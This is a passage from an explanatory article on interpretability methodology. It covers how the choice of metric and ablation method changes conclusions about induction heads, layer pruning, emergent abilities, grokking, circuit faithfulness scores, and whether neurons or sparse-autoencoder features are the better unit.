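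To separate them, Yin and Steinhardt ablated "with exclusion". They removed the heads with the highest induction scores but left in place any that were among the top 2% by FV score, and then did the reverse. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and varied the share of removed heads from 1 to 20%. Few-shot accuracy came from 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt, and the token-loss difference from 10,000 ordinary texts. These are the results with exclusion:

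| Model size | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | Similar for both types | Neither type clearly worse than random heads |
| Above 345M | FV heads matter more, increasingly so with size | Induction heads matter more, but less so with size |
| Above 1B | Removing induction heads is about as harmful as removing random heads | Induction heads still matter more |

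The ranking of the two head types thus reverses with the measure, in the same models and under the same kind of ablation. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones, but they also name two others. Earlier studies did not control for the correlation between the head types, and without that control, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Some earlier studies also used only small models, in which the two types matter about equally.

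The comparison somewhat favours FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for their effect on few-shot answers, and the induction heads for their attention patterns on random text. They selected and tested the heads on different tasks, so the result is not circular, but heads chosen for helping with few-shot prompts are still likely to do well on a few-shot test. The exclusion experiment shows that larger models can do without the pure induction heads. When a head scores high on both measures, however, the experiment doesn't show which of the head's two behaviours the model was using.

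### Why the loss measure favours induction heads

The token-loss difference is a subtraction, so it cancels any effect that is equally large at both positions. Suppose removing some heads raises the loss at position $t$ by $e(t)$. The token-loss difference then changes by $e(50) - e(500)$, which is zero if the heads are equally useful throughout the text. With invented numbers:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
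|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| FV heads removed | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads removed | 3.05 | 2.80 | 0.25 |

Here the model suffers more at both positions from losing its FV heads, but the difference only falls when it loses its induction heads.

Something close to this happens in real models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations with exclusion on a standard 3-billion-parameter model and on two variants that reuse layers. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. With 9% of heads removed, the rise in loss from removing FV heads levelled off early in the text, while the rise from removing induction heads kept growing. In the two variants, induction heads eventually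 mattered more for late tokens. In the standard model, FV heads mattered more even for late tokens, so plain loss and few-shot accuracy both favour FV heads, and only the token-loss difference favours induction heads.

A model can also get a high token-loss difference by predicting token 50 poorly. One variant, which runs some of its layers twice and has fewer parameters, improved more between early and late tokens than the standard model did, but its loss was still higher at the end of the text.

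In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model while ignoring its loss on every token that it could have predicted by copying from an earlier repetition. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss and left little training signal for copying. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. On 34 few-shot tasks that require producing an answer rather than extracting it from the prompt, such as naming a capital, it scored 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers made sure that the right answer never occurred among the examples, it scored higher than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%.

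The model's token-loss difference got worse during training, however. Anyone using only that score would have concluded that the model was losing its ability to learn in context. When Şahin and colleagues computed the score only on tokens that copying can't predict, the two models were statistically indistinguishable. Most of these results come from a single training run, though two more runs and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

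### Two findings under one name?

Most of the disagreement between the 2022 and 2025 papers goes away if the two measures have different names, as Yin and Steinhardt recommend, because the papers' findings can both be true of the same network. Olsson and colleagues defined their score openly, and Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads are important for that score in all but the smallest models.

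Olsson and colleagues expected loss to track performance on few-shot tasks on average. They also found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that pass the induction test and take part in translation or in matching abstract patterns. This made it plausible that induction heads also drive few-shot learning, but the evidence from larger models is now mostly against that broader claim.

Researchers who all score few-shot performance still disagree to some extent. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova ablated a few induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to random guessing, and the examples in the prompt no longer helped much on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute results like these to heads that have high scores of both types. They may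 be right, but they did not test those two models.

The tasks probably matter too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on synthetic token sequences whose regularities they must learn from the sequence itself. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, whereas removing equally many other heads had little effect. The performance of a 3-billion-parameter model also fell sharply but stayed above chance. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translation and antonyms, require an answer that is not in the prompt, so induction heads, which copy from the prompt, are less useful.

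Even the FV heads do not all help the model answer correctly. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested three Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, on labeling pairs of numbers A or B by a rule inferred from four examples. Some candidate FV heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it. In the 410-million-parameter model, on one family of rules, removing the supporting heads lowered the log probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups together left it almost unchanged, so a researcher who ablated them as one set would have concluded that they have no effect.

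On the other family of rules, the same model's results depended on the score. Removing both groups of heads lowered the average log probability contrast by 0.14 nats, so by that measure the heads help with the task. But it also raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, so by that measure they hinder it. The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose three prompts have contrasts of −0.1, −0.1 and 2.0, where a positive value means the model picks the right label. If an ablation changes them to 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the number of correct answers rises from one to three.

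### Layers that matter only when the model has to write

Studies of layer pruning have run into a similar problem. Layer pruning removes whole layers from a model to make it smaller and cheaper to run, so it is in effect a form of ablation. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) measured accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Accuracy stayed roughly level until the researchers had removed about half the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, or 20% in Qwen models. It then fell sharply to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Results like these led to the view that many deep layers contribute little.

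Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested whether the layers that appear important change with the scoring method. They removed layers at every depth from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways. Two of the methods use likelihood. The researcher supplies the possible answers and treats the one the model rates most likely as its answer. In the third, the model has to write its answer. Both likelihood scores fell mainly when the earliest layers were removed, and most of the other layers looked dispensable. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops.

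Song and colleagues show the MMLU results as curves and give numbers for other tests. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, removing early layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered the score by up to 30 percentage points, while removing middle or later layers had a negligible effect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, removing layers such as 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B caused large drops, of more than 50 points in the worst cases. But HellaSwag and GSM8K differ in subject as well as in scoring, so the MMLU comparison is better evidence that scoring matters.

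The contrast can be extreme. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed either eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Average over five tests | Full model | 8 attention layers removed | 8 MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Written answers | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

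Removing the MLP layers cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 48.4% to 0%, even though these layers appear to do little when performance is scored by the multiple-choice average. The attention layers appear to do nothing by that measure.

Part of the reason is that a multiple-choice question only requires comparing a few options once, and a moderate disturbance often leaves the best option in front. To write an answer, the model has to rank an acceptable token first among its entire vocabulary at every step, and each mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. He et al. also point to the softmax, which can turn small changes in logits into large changes in probability. If a solution takes 100 tokens and each has an independent 99% chance of being acceptable, about 37% of solutions come out right, compared with 0.6% if the chance is 95%.

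Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *The Benchmark Illusion* by putting the same questions in both formats. They removed half of the individual weights of Qwen3-8B, rather than whole layers, and kept only questions that the full model had answered correctly in both formats. For 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model could still choose the right answer from a list but could no longer write it. The first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 for such questions, so it was usually still among the model's top few candidates. On a smaller set of questions, pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's top-ranked output from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions for which at least one of ten random samples was correct barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Likelihood scoring is therefore a reasonable test of whether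 a model still has some trace of an answer, but a poor test of whether the model will give that answer.

The layers that matter also seem to depend on the task, not just the format of the answer. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token of the answer, so the model did not have to write at length. Removing single layers near the middle still substantially lowered both the log probability of the correct token and the accuracy. Summarising news articles, which does require longer writing, was largely unaffected by removing most single layers. So some middle layers seem to be needed for arithmetic under either kind of scoring, and a test like HellaSwag does not reveal them because it contains no arithmetic.

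Retraining did not remove the gap either. Shrestha and colleagues pruned a quarter of Llama's layers and fine-tuned the model on answers generated by the original. It then kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on written ones. Even when they trained a pruned Llama specifically on GSM8K problems, its accuracy on the test problems peaked at 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. If pruning had only made the model worse at writing in the right format, this training should have restored more of its accuracy.

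### Sudden and gradual change

How one scores performance can also affect when an ability seems to appear. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones, with little sign of improvement in between. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from the score. If a correct answer has $n$ tokens and the model gets each one right with an independent probability $q$, then

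$$P(\text{all correct}) = q^n, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} = n(1-q)$$

For an answer of ten tokens, steady progress in $q$ looks like this:

| Each token right | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens on average |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

As $q$, the probability that a model gets each token right, increases, the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, while the average number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many characters or tokens were wrong, the jumps in performance largely turned into smooth curves. With larger test sets, they also found that the smaller models' accuracy was above zero.

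Wei replied that for a question like 15 + 23 only the exact answer is useful, so exact scoring measures what people care about. That is a fair defence of the score, but it doesn't show that anything sudden happens inside the model. Du and colleagues raised a more serious difficulty in 2024, when they plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. On several tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, and on multiple-choice tests this was true even with continuous scores. Thresholds in the score therefore explain many of the reported jumps, but probably not all.

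In-context learning is an awkward case for the idea that continuous measures always show gradual change. The token-loss difference is continuous, and it jumped in Olsson and colleagues' models. Few-shot accuracy counts only correct answers, and in Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models it rose gradually. It began to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared, around step 1,000 of 143,000. FV scores started to climb only at around step 16,000 and then increased slowly until the end of training. (With eight checkpoints per model, these dates are rough, and averaging over many tasks smooths the accuracy curve.)

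The jump was real, but it was a jump in copying. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, the token-loss difference did not rise suddenly on tokens that copying can't predict. The model they trained without copying never had the jump, but it learned the tasks that need new answers at about the same time as the ordinary model.

Averages can also hide sudden changes. Ordinary training loss is averaged over a huge number of tokens of every kind, and Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of arithmetic, for example, would make only a microscopic difference to the loss curve. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that each skill developed smoothly.

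Grokking shows a sudden change that neither a threshold nor copying can explain. Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes memorise their training examples quickly, fail on new ones for a long time, and then improve rapidly. Nanda and colleagues studied this in 2023 in a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113, meaning that the sum wraps round to 0 at 113. They worked out what the trained network does. It represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ as waves of a few key frequencies, and combines them into logits for each possible answer $c$ that are roughly a sum of terms

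$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right)$$

with one term for each key frequency $k$. Every term is at its maximum when $c$ is the correct answer.

This knowledge let the researchers follow the mechanism through training with two new measures. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the part of the output that uses the key frequencies is kept, and it shows how well the new mechanism works by itself. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training examples when that part is removed, and it shows how well the network can still do by memorising. Restricted loss started to fall well before performance on new examples improved, and excluded loss rose in the meantime. The mechanism had been growing gradually before the rapid improvement, which came when the network discarded what it had memorised and this stopped interfering with its answers to new examples.

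Loss on new examples is a continuous measure, but it also fell abruptly, so replacing accuracy with loss would not have revealed the gradual part. Later in 2023, Varma and colleagues explained the change as a competition between memorisation and the general mechanism, which training comes to favour because it produces equally large logits with smaller weights. They predicted that a network that had learned to generalise would go back to memorising if trained further on a much smaller dataset, and they observed this. Nanda and colleagues' measures depend on the key frequencies, which they could identify only by analysing the finished network, so such measures are not available for an ability whose mechanism nobody has worked out yet.

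## Why can one circuit score anywhere from below 0% to above 100%?

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their IOI circuit in 2022. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports retests of the same circuit with other reasonable versions of the test, in which some scores were above 100% and some were below 0%.

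### How faithfulness is computed

Let $LD_M$ be the full model's logit difference between Mary and John, and $LD_C$ the logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated. Wang and colleagues' score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{LD_C}{LD_M} \times 100\%$$

At 100%, the circuit puts Mary ahead of John by the same margin as the full model does. Above 100%, the margin is larger, which happens when the parts outside the circuit were, on balance, reducing it. Below 0%, the circuit puts John ahead.

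Many newer papers subtract a baseline first. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component ablated. The baseline can matter a lot. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit 1.78, so the first formula gives 50%. If the replacement values come from a prompt whose answer is John, the fully ablated model might score −3.56, and the second formula gives 5.34 / 7.12, or 75%. If they come from sentences with unrelated names, the baseline is near zero and the two formulas roughly agree.

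Researchers also disagree about whether 120% is better than 100%. It is better if the aim is to find the parts that help with the task, but it is an error of 20 points if the aim is to reproduce what the model does. Mueller and colleagues report a score for each aim. They plot faithfulness against circuit size and measure the area under the curve for the first aim, and the area between the curve and 100% for the second. Some papers use "faithfulness" for a different quantity. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), it is a KL divergence, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

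### Six choices in one ablation

Even with the formula fixed, the researcher still has to decide how to ablate. Miller and colleagues list six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or learned features |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt |
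| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Put corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run |
| Set | Change the circuit, or change everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two of them had made the same six choices.

A circuit's score can depend on whether researchers ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node, such as an attention head, sends the replacement to every later part of the model, while ablating an edge sends it to only one. Suppose a circuit includes a previous token head and a name mover but not the direct connection between them. Ablating the nodes outside the circuit leaves both heads intact, so the name mover still receives the previous token head's output. Ablating the edges outside the circuit cuts that connection. The node test therefore measures a larger circuit than the one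 in the diagram.

The last two choices interact similarly. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, a researcher can run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean values. Both tests compare the result with the full model. But in the second test, parts outside the circuit can receive the restored values and pass them on, so connections that the circuit doesn't include may contribute to the result.

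(Replacing a part's activation with its value on another prompt is often called resampling, or resample ablation. It is the same operation as activation patching from a corrupted prompt.)

### The IOI circuit retested

Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, and used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues changed these details and found the following:

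| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use resampled values instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the averages | Higher |
| Use only "John and Mary … John" prompts, not "Mary and John … John" | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

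The first row is the most troubling. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions tests their hypothesis most closely. The median score in that test was well over 100%, so the excluded connections must have been lowering the logit difference on balance, which a reader would not guess from a score of 87%.

Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

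The other circuits they retested were sensitive too. For the docstring task, edge ablation gave much higher scores with averages than with resampled values. A possible source of such a gap is easier to see in a Pythia 2.8B circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When the researchers replaced the whole model's activations with averages, the model got about 33% right, as expected from guessing. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it got 0%, because those values carried a specific wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The original work aimed to locate where recall happens, not to find a complete circuit, so this result does not refute it.

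Newer work shows equally large gaps. *CircuitKIT* reports a neuron-level IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B that scores 0.89 under patching and −0.35 under zero ablation. There, the circuit's logit difference was −0.57, compared with 1.69 for the full model, so the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. A better search method found a circuit that scored 1.00 under patching and 0.24 under zero ablation. That circuit gives the right name the higher logit in both tests, but its two scores still differ widely.

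### Ratio of averages or average of ratios

The last row of the table comes from arithmetic alone. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided. One could also divide for each prompt and then average. Two invented prompts show how far apart the results can be:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
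| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

The circuit scores 89% (2 / 2.25) if we take the ratio of the averages, slightly below the model, but 137.5% if we average the ratios, more than a third above it.

The two methods give the prompts different weights. If $r_i$ is the ratio for prompt $i$, then

$$\frac{\sum_i LD_{C,i}}{\sum_i LD_{M,i}} = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{LD_{M,i}}{\sum_j LD_{M,j}}$$

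The ratio of averages weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference in favor of the right name, so prompt 1 counts for 89% of the total. The average of ratios weights both prompts equally, which is a problem when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If we add a third prompt on which the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.5, that prompt's ratio is 5,000% and the average of ratios jumps to 1,758%. If the model's logit difference were −0.01 instead, the average would be −1,575%. The ratio of averages would be close to 100% in both cases.

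Wu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. They measured the circuit's error as the distance of its score from 1. For one prompt the error was about 20, although most prompts with the same template had small errors. Extreme errors mostly occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero, and on those prompts the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller. The division explains only part of the error, because when the model's effect is small, the contributions are also spread over more edges, so a circuit of a given size leaves out a larger share of them.

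Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of averages, which is more stable and matches how search algorithms usually build a circuit, by averaging each edge's score over the prompts. This is a good reason not to read much into a score of 10,000%, but it does not address Miller and colleagues' worry about individual prompts, since errors can cancel in an average. If the model's logit differences are 2 and 2 and the circuit's are 0 and 4, the ratio of averages and the average of ratios are both exactly 100%, and only the spread across prompts shows that the circuit is wrong by 2 logits on each one.

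The problem is worse for researchers who want to explain a single answer, because they have no other prompts to average over. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) scored circuits in Llama-3.2-1B on three multiple-choice questions about marketing and got 215%, 132% and −157%. They measured how much more probability the right option got than the average wrong option. On the question where the circuit scored 132%, this margin was 0.17 for the full model, 0.39 for the model on the corrupted question and 0.09 for the circuit. The circuit did worse than the full model but still scored above 100%, because the model happened to do better on the corrupted question, which made the denominator negative, so a lower margin raised the score.

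Wu and Barez propose a score that stays between 0 and 1:

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(M) - m(C)}{m(M) - m(\text{corrupted})}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

This bounded score penalises overshooting and undershooting equally, and gives the three circuits 0, 0.68 and 0. But it gives a circuit that does nothing the same score as one that prefers the wrong answer. *CircuitKIT* keeps the sign because a bounded score would have turned its −0.35 into 0 and hidden the reversal.

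### An edge that carries only positions

Nobody knows the correct circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to say which ablation is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used a toy transformer with weights compiled from a short program. Its task, X-Proportion, is to output at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

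One edge runs from the input directly to the model's only active attention head. The head uses nothing from this edge except the positions of the characters. In simplified form, the edge carries

$$e_i(x) = p_i + c_i(x)$$

at position $i$, where $p_i$ depends only on the position and $c_i(x)$ on the character, which the head ignores. Resampling from another input $x'$ replaces this with $p_i + c_i(x')$. The position is still there, so the output does not change at all. Zero ablation removes $p_i$ and damages the output. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, although the model and its program are the same in both cases.

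This result had to happen, because resampling cannot detect a part that only carries information shared by all the prompts, however much the model depends on it. A resampling experiment that leaves out this edge is therefore not evidence that the model doesn't need positions.

This mismatch had already distorted a 2023 comparison of search algorithms. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, which is right for zero ablation, but the three algorithms they tested searched by resampling and so appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges that resampling requires, and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly in this toy model and in a second one that reverses a sequence. Miller and colleagues warn that overlap with a published circuit can also be misleading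 if the researchers who found it used a different ablation.

### Noise against replaced tokens

Corrupting a prompt with random noise means researchers do not need a second prompt with matching tokens, but it gives the model an input unlike any it was trained on.

In their factual recall experiments on GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda measured the effect of restoring MLP layers at the last subject token. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. This kind of peak had led Meng and colleagues to their conclusion about the middle layers. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a different one instead, the peak was barely visible, whether they scored it by probability or by logit difference. The peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

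The two methods also picked out different heads in the IOI task. With probability as the metric, replacement found one name mover and three S-inhibition heads. Adding noise to the second "John" missed the name mover and one of the S-inhibition heads, but revealed a duplicate token head that replacement missed. It also made head 0.10, another duplicate token head, look harmful, although this head normally helps.

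Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism they are trying to study. Under noise, head 0.10, which is in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings directly, largely lost its usual attention pattern. The name movers gave the indirect object an average of 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts, but under noise they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Replacement left the pattern intact with the names exchanged. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then brought back the entire logit difference after replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

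This is good evidence that noise distorts the IOI mechanism. It is weaker evidence against the peak in factual recall, which they did not check in the same way and do not call an illusion. Noise does not always give sharper results than replacement, which produced more concentrated effects on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson propose a principled way to choose the replacement value. They point out that an ablation can hurt a model's performance by deleting the information a part was carrying, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. In the sports example, deleting the athlete's sport should reduce the model to guessing, at 33%, and the further fall to 0% comes from inserting a different sport.

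To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace a part's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M_A(x, a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with part $A$ set to $a$, and $L$ is the distance from the full model's output, such as the KL divergence. There is no formula for $a^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the average activation.

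No other replacement that ignores the current prompt can give a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. Zero and the average are constants, so neither can beat the best one. Resampling picks a random constant for each prompt, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than these replacements do, so any extra loss they cause must come from spoofing.

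For the median head or MLP of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as random resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Among circuits with 1,000 edges, the best under optimal ablation had a 62% lower loss than the best under mean ablation.

Li and Janson also used it in place of noise to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. Restoring layers around 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. So a gentler corruption does not necessarily shrink the differences between layers, even though replacing the subject did so for the MLPs.

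Another of their arguments is less convincing. Under other ablations, they found circuits smaller than the one Wang and colleagues identified by hand, with a loss about 85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the manual one by only 29%. They take this as a point in favour of optimal ablation, since the manual circuit came from a careful study of the mechanism. But that assumes the manual circuit is roughly correct, which is what faithfulness tests are supposed to check.

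In practice, the advantage of optimal ablation also depends on the test. When Mueller and colleagues searched for circuits with different ablations, optimal and mean ablation did about equally well, and values from paired corrupted prompts did better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.30 with optimal ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with corrupted prompts. However, they scored every circuit with values from corrupted prompts, which favours circuits found the same way, and they fitted the constants for optimal ablation separately from the circuit to save computation.

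Under optimal ablation, what belongs in a circuit still depends on how the researcher fits the constants. In the X-Proportion model, fitting a separate constant for each position can recover $p_i$, so the edge drops out of the circuit. The edge has to stay in if all positions share one constant.

### Does each ablation ask its own question?

Miller and colleagues respond to this disagreement by arguing that the ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model expect a name should use zero ablation. One who wants to know how the model picks the right name, given that it expects one, should replace activations with their averages over similar sentences. If they are right, the same circuit can have two very different scores without contradiction.

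This works well for the X-Proportion edge, where both answers are correct and have clear meanings. A low score under zero ablation is harder to interpret in a trained model. The circuit may be missing the part that predicts a name, or the zeros may have disrupted parts that were working. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, avoids zeros because they can produce activations the model never normally has, so a researcher cannot tell whether an edge mattered or the input was just unfamiliar. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with averages instead of zeros as a check.

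The reply fails for several of the choices in the IOI retest. The larger sample is the better estimate, because nobody is interested in how a circuit performs relative to the average of seven particular sentences. As Miller and colleagues say, the choice between ablating nodes and edges should follow from the claim, so if the circuit is a set of edges, the test should ablate edges. The order of averaging determines how much each prompt counts, which is unrelated to what the circuit is supposed to do.

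One ablation can test a claim more strictly than another. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights at zero to make their circuits easier to understand. The paper tests each circuit by setting every part of the model outside it to that part's average value. If those parts are irrelevant, replacing them with any value they take on ordinary text should also do no harm. In early experiments, this stricter test was much harder to pass. The paper argues that using averages loses little, partly because it leads to more complete circuits than activation patching does. That may be a good practical reason to prefer averages, but a circuit that passes with averages and fails with ordinary values has not been shown to work without the rest of the model.

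## Are neurons or learned features the better unit?

A circuit's faithfulness also depends on the kind of unit it is built from. Accounting for the same behaviour can take a hundred units of one kind or several thousand of another, and researchers tend to prefer the kind that needs fewer. By that standard, the features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed much better than neurons for some years. Newer work traces most of that advantage to where researchers measured the neurons and how they ranked them.

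### More features than neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, although researchers first hoped that each neuron would represent one thing. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues explored an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

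For example, two neurons can hold three features at angles of 120 degrees:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The first neuron takes part in all three features, so its activation alone isn't enough to tell which one is present. If only feature 1 is present, the dot products of the activation vector with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold at zero identifies it. If features 1 and 2 are both present, their dot products are each 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. It also works better in larger spaces, which have room for many nearly perpendicular directions.

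If this is how networks store features, researchers need to find the directions, and SAEs are the most popular tool for that. An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

where $f(x)$ lists how active each feature is, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets most of the list to zero, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. The standard version is trained to minimise $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_1$. The first term rewards an accurate copy of $x$, and the second rewards low feature activations, which in practice leaves few features active. TopK SAEs, a newer type, keep only the $k$ largest activations instead.

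*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits made of learned features with circuits made of neurons in Pythia-70M. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Crowdworkers also rated the features as more interpretable than the neurons.

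The comparison slightly favored features, as Marks and colleagues pointed out. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the feature circuits could include the leftover error as a separate component. That error is a whole vector, so it can carry much more information than one neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, performance dropped severely.

### When a single entry is special

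A more important detail, given in a footnote to the same paper, is that Marks and colleagues counted any single entry of an activation vector as a neuron, whether or not it came out of a nonlinear function. They took these entries from the residual stream and from the outputs of attention layers and MLPs.

To see why this matters, consider a simple MLP:

$$a = \sigma(W_{in}\,x), \qquad m = W_{out}\,a$$

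The entries of $a$ are the MLP activations, which are neurons in the narrow sense. The entries of $m$ are the MLP outputs, which go into the residual stream. Individual entries of $m$ have no special role because one can rotate the stream freely.

The same trick fails for $a$, because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. Rotating the activations by a matrix $R$ would be harmless only if $\sigma(Rz) = R\,\sigma(z)$ for every input $z$. For example, the common function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns $z = (1, -1)$ into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating $z$ first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The order matters, so the network's own axes, called a privileged basis, differ from any others one might draw. The architecture encourages features to line up with single entries but does not guarantee that they will.

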